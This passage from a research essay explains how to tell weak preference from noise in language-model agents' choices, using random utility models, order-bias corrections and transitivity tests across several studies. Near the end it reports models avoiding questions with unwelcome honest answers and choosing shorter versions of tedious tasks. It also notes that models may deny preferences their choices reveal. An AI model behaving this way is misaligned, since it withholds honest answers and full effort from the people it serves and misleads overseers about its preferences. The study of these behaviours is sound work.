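Järviniemi and colleagues found that models responded to incentives in the direction expected of goal-driven behaviour, but that features unrelated to those incentives mattered about as much. These results fit neither extreme, so the disagreement is partly empirical, and testing agents in new contexts can help settle it. If a short description of a motive predicts an agent's choices in those contexts, it is useful even if nothing inside the model corresponds neatly to it. If it doesn't predict them, the company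 knows only how the agent behaves on inputs similar to the ones it tested.

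## What a split choice says about preference and uncertainty

Suppose the support agent handles the same dispute 20 times, issuing a refund in ten runs and escalating in the other ten. Its true probability of issuing a refund could be from about 0.30 to 0.70. More runs would narrow that range, but they wouldn't show why the agent splits. At least four explanations are possible, and each predicts a different response to a follow-up test.

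| Explanation | Follow-up test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is nearly indifferent | Raise the stakes by making one option slightly better, then the other | A small improvement tips the choice either way |
| The agent lacks a fact | Supply the fact, in two versions that point opposite ways | The agent chooses firmly in both versions, and differently |
| The instruction is ambiguous | Clarify the request, once for each reading | Each clarification produces a firm choice, with the facts unchanged |
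| Chance differences early in the reasoning lead to firm but opposite choices | Resample from later steps of several runs | Each later prefix gives a firm choice, but the prefixes disagree |

The researcher should first swap the order of the options, because an agent that always picks the first tool on the list will also split evenly if the order is random.

### Running the four tests

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o whether it would prefer a car or $3,000, and it answered "A" whichever option had that label. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. The model therefore switches from the car to the money somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000, which is consistent with being nearly indifferent at $3,000.

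The steps between levels of pain need to be small to find the level that would leave a model undecided. Bianco and Shiller attached pain to the highest-scoring number in their game and drew 50 answers at each level of pain. Gemma almost never picked that number, which shows that mentioning pain affects the choice, but not how much pain would leave the model undecided.

If small improvements to either option leave the split unchanged, near-indifference is a poor explanation. The agent may choose very noisily, or it may have no ranking of the two options, which Mazeika and colleagues call a preferential gap.

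To test for missing knowledge, the researcher could state in one version that the customer bought the item ten days ago and in another that it was 90 days ago. Using both guards against the possibility that any extra sentence about the purchase makes refunds more likely. Even if the agent stays split, missing knowledge may have caused the original split, because the agent may not use the fact it is given. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found this problem in games with hidden information, such as an opponent's card. A model's inferred beliefs influenced its actions more when written into its prompt than when they were only internal, but writing them there didn't consistently improve its results.

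An instruction to settle disputes "quickly and carefully" is ambiguous when the two goals conflict. The researcher can write one version of the instruction that puts speed first and another that puts care first. Letting the agent decline to choose is an easier first step. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also offered 24 models the answers "equal preference" and "depends". When the models stated their preferences, they gave one of these answers between 48.2 and 100 percent of the time. "Depends" suggests a missing fact or an unclear request, while "equal preference" suggests indifference, although a model may describe its own choice wrongly.

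For the last test, the researcher could cut ten runs off just before the tool call and sample ten new actions from each. If the agent were still undecided at that point, the new actions would split evenly between the options in every run.

This test shows when the choice became firm, but not why the reasoning diverged. An indifferent agent might pick a side at random and then argue for it, and an agent that doesn't know the purchase date might guess it. The fourth explanation can therefore be true alongside any of the others. If the agent's reasoning leads to the same action in all new runs once the date is stated, guessing the date probably caused the divergence.

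### A weak preference or a noisy chooser

Psychologists developed random utility models to explain why people choose differently when they face the same options again. As *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) explains, Louis Thurstone's 1927 model gives each option a value that varies randomly around an average. The chooser takes whichever option has the higher value at that moment. If the values are independent and normally distributed, with averages μ and standard deviations σ, then

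P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. R. Duncan Luce's 1959 rule instead gives each option a fixed positive weight v:

P(A over B) = v_A / (v_A + v_B)

If each weight is e^(u/s), where u is the option's value and s is the size of the noise, Luce's rule gives the probability of choosing A as the logistic function of (u_A − u_B)/s. In both models, the choice probability depends on the difference in value divided by the size of the noise. A share close to one half can therefore come from a weak preference or from a strong preference in a noisy chooser.

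Raising the stakes can help separate preference from uncertainty. Suppose two agents each refund a customer 55 percent of the time, and the researcher then increases the refund amount, which makes both less willing to give it. An agent's value gap, as used below, is the increase that would make it indifferent between refunding and refusing.

| Agent | Value gap | Noise | Refund share now | After adding $10 | After adding $50 |
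|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preference | $2 | $10 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Noisy chooser | $20 | $100 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

The current shares are identical, but the agents respond very differently to an extra $50. The test measures value and noise only in dollars, and it assumes that the noise stays the same as the amount changes. It can't show how much a dollar matters to the agent, because halving every value and all the noise would leave the shares unchanged.

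This problem remains for language models, even though a researcher can read their logits and often knows the temperature. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that when a single token determines the choice, softmax sampling is exactly a random utility model in which the logits are the values and the temperature sets the noise. But to infer preferences from logits, they assume that each logit is an underlying value multiplied by an unknown constant, plus a term shared by all options. A small logit difference could therefore mean that the values are close or that the constant is small. If the agent reasons before choosing, variation in its reasoning adds noise that the temperature setting doesn't measure directly.

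### Testing shares for consistency

Although one share can't separate value from noise, several shares can show whether a single set of values could explain them all. Suppose the agent favours a full refund (A) over store credit (B) by 3 to 1, and store credit over escalation (C) by 2 to 1. Under Luce's rule, the odds are ratios of weights, so they multiply:

v_A / v_C = (v_A / v_B) × (v_B / v_C) = 3 × 2 = 6

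The agent should therefore favour a full refund over escalation by 6 to 1, a share of 0.86. Thurstone's model with equal noise predicts about 6.4 to 1, so this test can hardly tell the two models apart. Other results would have different meanings:

| Share of A over C | What the result would mean |
|---|---|
| 0.86 | The shares fit Luce's rule |
| 0.80 | One ranking can explain the shares, but the noise doesn't have the form Luce's rule requires |
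| 0.70 | One ranking is still possible if some options are noisier than others, or the agent may switch between rankings |
| 0.40 | The choices form a cycle, so no single ranking fits |

The first two rows satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the share of A over C to be at least as large as the other two shares. The third satisfies only the weak version, which requires that share to be at least one half. A result of 17 out of 20 for A over C (interval 0.64 to 0.95) would be evidence against a cycle but couldn't distinguish between the first three rows.

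*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes a test of whether a single ranking of seven moral principles can predict the direction of every pairwise choice with a probability of at least 0.5, or at least 0.9 in a stricter version. An agent that chose by tossing a fair coin would pass the first version with any ranking, so passing it isn't evidence of a strong preference.

Luce's rule also predicts that adding an option leaves the odds between the existing options unchanged. Suppose a full refund, store credit and escalation have weights of 6, 2 and 1. If only the first two are available, the agent chooses them with shares of 0.75 and 0.25. Adding escalation changes the shares to 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11, but the odds of a full refund over store credit are still 3 to 1. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Softmax guarantees it among the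 tokens of a single prompt, but adding an option changes the prompt and can change every logit.

An agent can violate Luce's rule for sensible reasons. Suppose the agent splits evenly between refunding the customer's card and escalating, and the researcher adds an equally attractive option, a refund by bank transfer. Luce's rule predicts that the agent will choose each option a third of the time. An agent that first decides whether to refund and then how would still escalate half the time and choose each kind of refund a quarter of the time. It would violate Luce's rule but could still have a stable preference. A new option can also give the agent information, as when a "report fraud" tool makes it suspect fraud.

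A complete reversal is harder to explain this way. *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, the documentation for the PrefGraph software library, describes a test of GPT-4o-mini on decisions such as routing support tickets and screening job applicants. In one case, the model chose a phone screen over putting the applicant on hold. When rejection was added as a third option, making hold the middle option, the model chose hold. At a temperature of 0, the model made 37 reversals across 1,250 three-option menus.

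Some of these reversals may have involved nearly tied options, since at that temperature a tiny change in the logits can switch the answer. Buchanan and Foster found near-perfect transitivity in choices between financial assets, but adding an asset that was clearly worse than another could change how strongly a model favoured one of the original two. The order of the options stayed relatively stable, so this instability was visible only when a model was close to indifferent. An agent that splits its choices evenly is therefore the most likely to change its choice when someone adds a tool it doesn't use.

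### Utility engineering

Mazeika and colleagues fitted Thurstone's model to the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to a fall in global poverty, and asked each model which of two it would prefer, with only "A" or "B" allowed as an answer. For most experiments, they ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, then combined the results from both orders of the two outcomes. The fit gave each outcome an average value and its own amount of noise.

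The fitted values predicted choices more accurately for larger models, and cycles became rarer. The largest models produced cycles in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples, while an agent choosing at random would produce them in 25 percent. This is good evidence that the choices weren't arbitrary.

The most widely discussed result was an exchange rate between human lives, according to which GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. To calculate such rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country,

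U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of lives, and then found the numbers with equal value. The overall scale of the noise cancels out, as it does in the refund example when the agent becomes indifferent.

A nearly even split can produce an extreme exchange rate. If two countries have the same a and their b values differ by 0.46, the exchange rate is e^(0.46/a), which is 1.6 when a is 1 and 10 when a is 0.2. With a standard deviation of 1 for each outcome, the model would in either case choose the favoured country only 63 percent of the time when the numbers of lives were equal. A tenfold rate can therefore mean that the model barely responds to the number of lives, not that it strongly favours one country.

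The answer may not show what the model would do if it had to choose between patients. The model was asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, not whom it would save, and news that someone has survived a terminal illness also implies that the person was ill.

### Order bias and forced choices

Averaging over both orders can hide a preference. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), position decided 72 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's choices about product descriptions it had written. The model favoured the model-written text in 83 percent of the choices that stayed the same in both orders, compared with 63 percent of all choices.

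Mazeika and colleagues reply that always answering "A" is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. They cite the example of the car and the finding that averaging the two orders made the fitted values better at predicting new choices. Both results also fit a simpler explanation, in which the model has a fixed bias toward whichever option comes first. Averaging would remove much of that bias, and a large enough change in the sum of money would outweigh it.

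The two explanations lead to different estimates. Suppose an agent's log-odds of choosing a refund are 0.5 without any order effect, and listing an option first adds 3 to the log-odds of choosing it. The agent would choose the refund 97 percent of the time when it is listed first and 8 percent when it is listed second, an average of 52 percent. Without the order effect, it would choose the refund 62 percent of the time. *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting language models that act as judges, therefore estimates the order effect as a separate term in a model based on Luce's rule.

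A more serious objection to the exchange rates is that the model was forced to choose. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o about lives in the same 11 countries. It ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but on a five-point scale it answered "No preference" for every pair.

Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, noting that a model may deny favouring one country when asked directly, even though its choices show a pattern. Developers may well have trained models to give the neutral answer. But a model that is almost indifferent could honestly report no preference and still lean slightly one way when forced to choose. Neither experiment shows that this leaning would affect a decision that included a neutral option.

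Mazeika and colleagues also found that the fitted values correlated strongly across languages, wordings and option labels. This suggests the ranking is fairly stable for the two models they tested. It is weaker evidence about the strength of the preferences, because the correlation would still be perfect if a new wording halved every difference in value.

### One ranking or several

A model could also follow different rankings in different runs. If it follows one ranking in half of its runs and the reverse in the other half, every pair of options splits evenly, even though the model is never indifferent. Mixing rankings can also create cycles. Suppose the model ranks the options A, B, C in a third of runs, B, C, A in another third, and C, A, B in the rest. Then it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each in two-thirds of runs.

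In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for such mixtures in seven open models. The models compared 50 items in each of four areas: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. For nearly all combinations of model and task, the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity more than a single ranking with equal, independent noise would allow. The violations remained when the wording and order were fixed.

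These results don't contradict the low rate of cycles in Mazeika and colleagues' study, because strong transitivity is a stricter test than the absence of cycles. They also don't rule out most versions of that study's Thurstone model, which lets some outcomes be noisier than others.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted mixtures of up to five rankings, which usually predicted new comparisons at least as well as a single ranking. On moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed almost five. Several rankings didn't always mean several sets of values. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1's main ranking placed Denver 41st, while two others, which together made up 41 percent of the mixture, placed it third. Missing knowledge explains that difference better than competing values do.

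This is the closest evidence for the fourth explanation of a split choice, but it is indirect. Chawla and colleagues inferred the rankings from final answers, and they acknowledge that correlated noise could produce similar patterns. Resampling from later steps in each run would test more directly whether the agent settles on one ranking as it reasons.

### Choices with consequences

Most of these studies used hypothetical outcomes, but Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models begin the task they chose. They also fitted position bias as a separate term. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. Models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, with odds of about 6 to 1 against these questions relative to the comparison group. They also chose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was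 tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative.

A model may consistently prefer one outcome and still work no better to bring it about, so even a very consistent choice share is poor evidence of how hard an agent will work for the outcome it chooses. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted values to the choices of seven models, and these values predicted new choices with 94 percent accuracy. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the model's favoured outcome 51.2 percent of the time, with an interval of 48.7 to 53.6. A direct appeal for effort raised the equivalent figure to 76.8 percent, so the models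 had room to improve.
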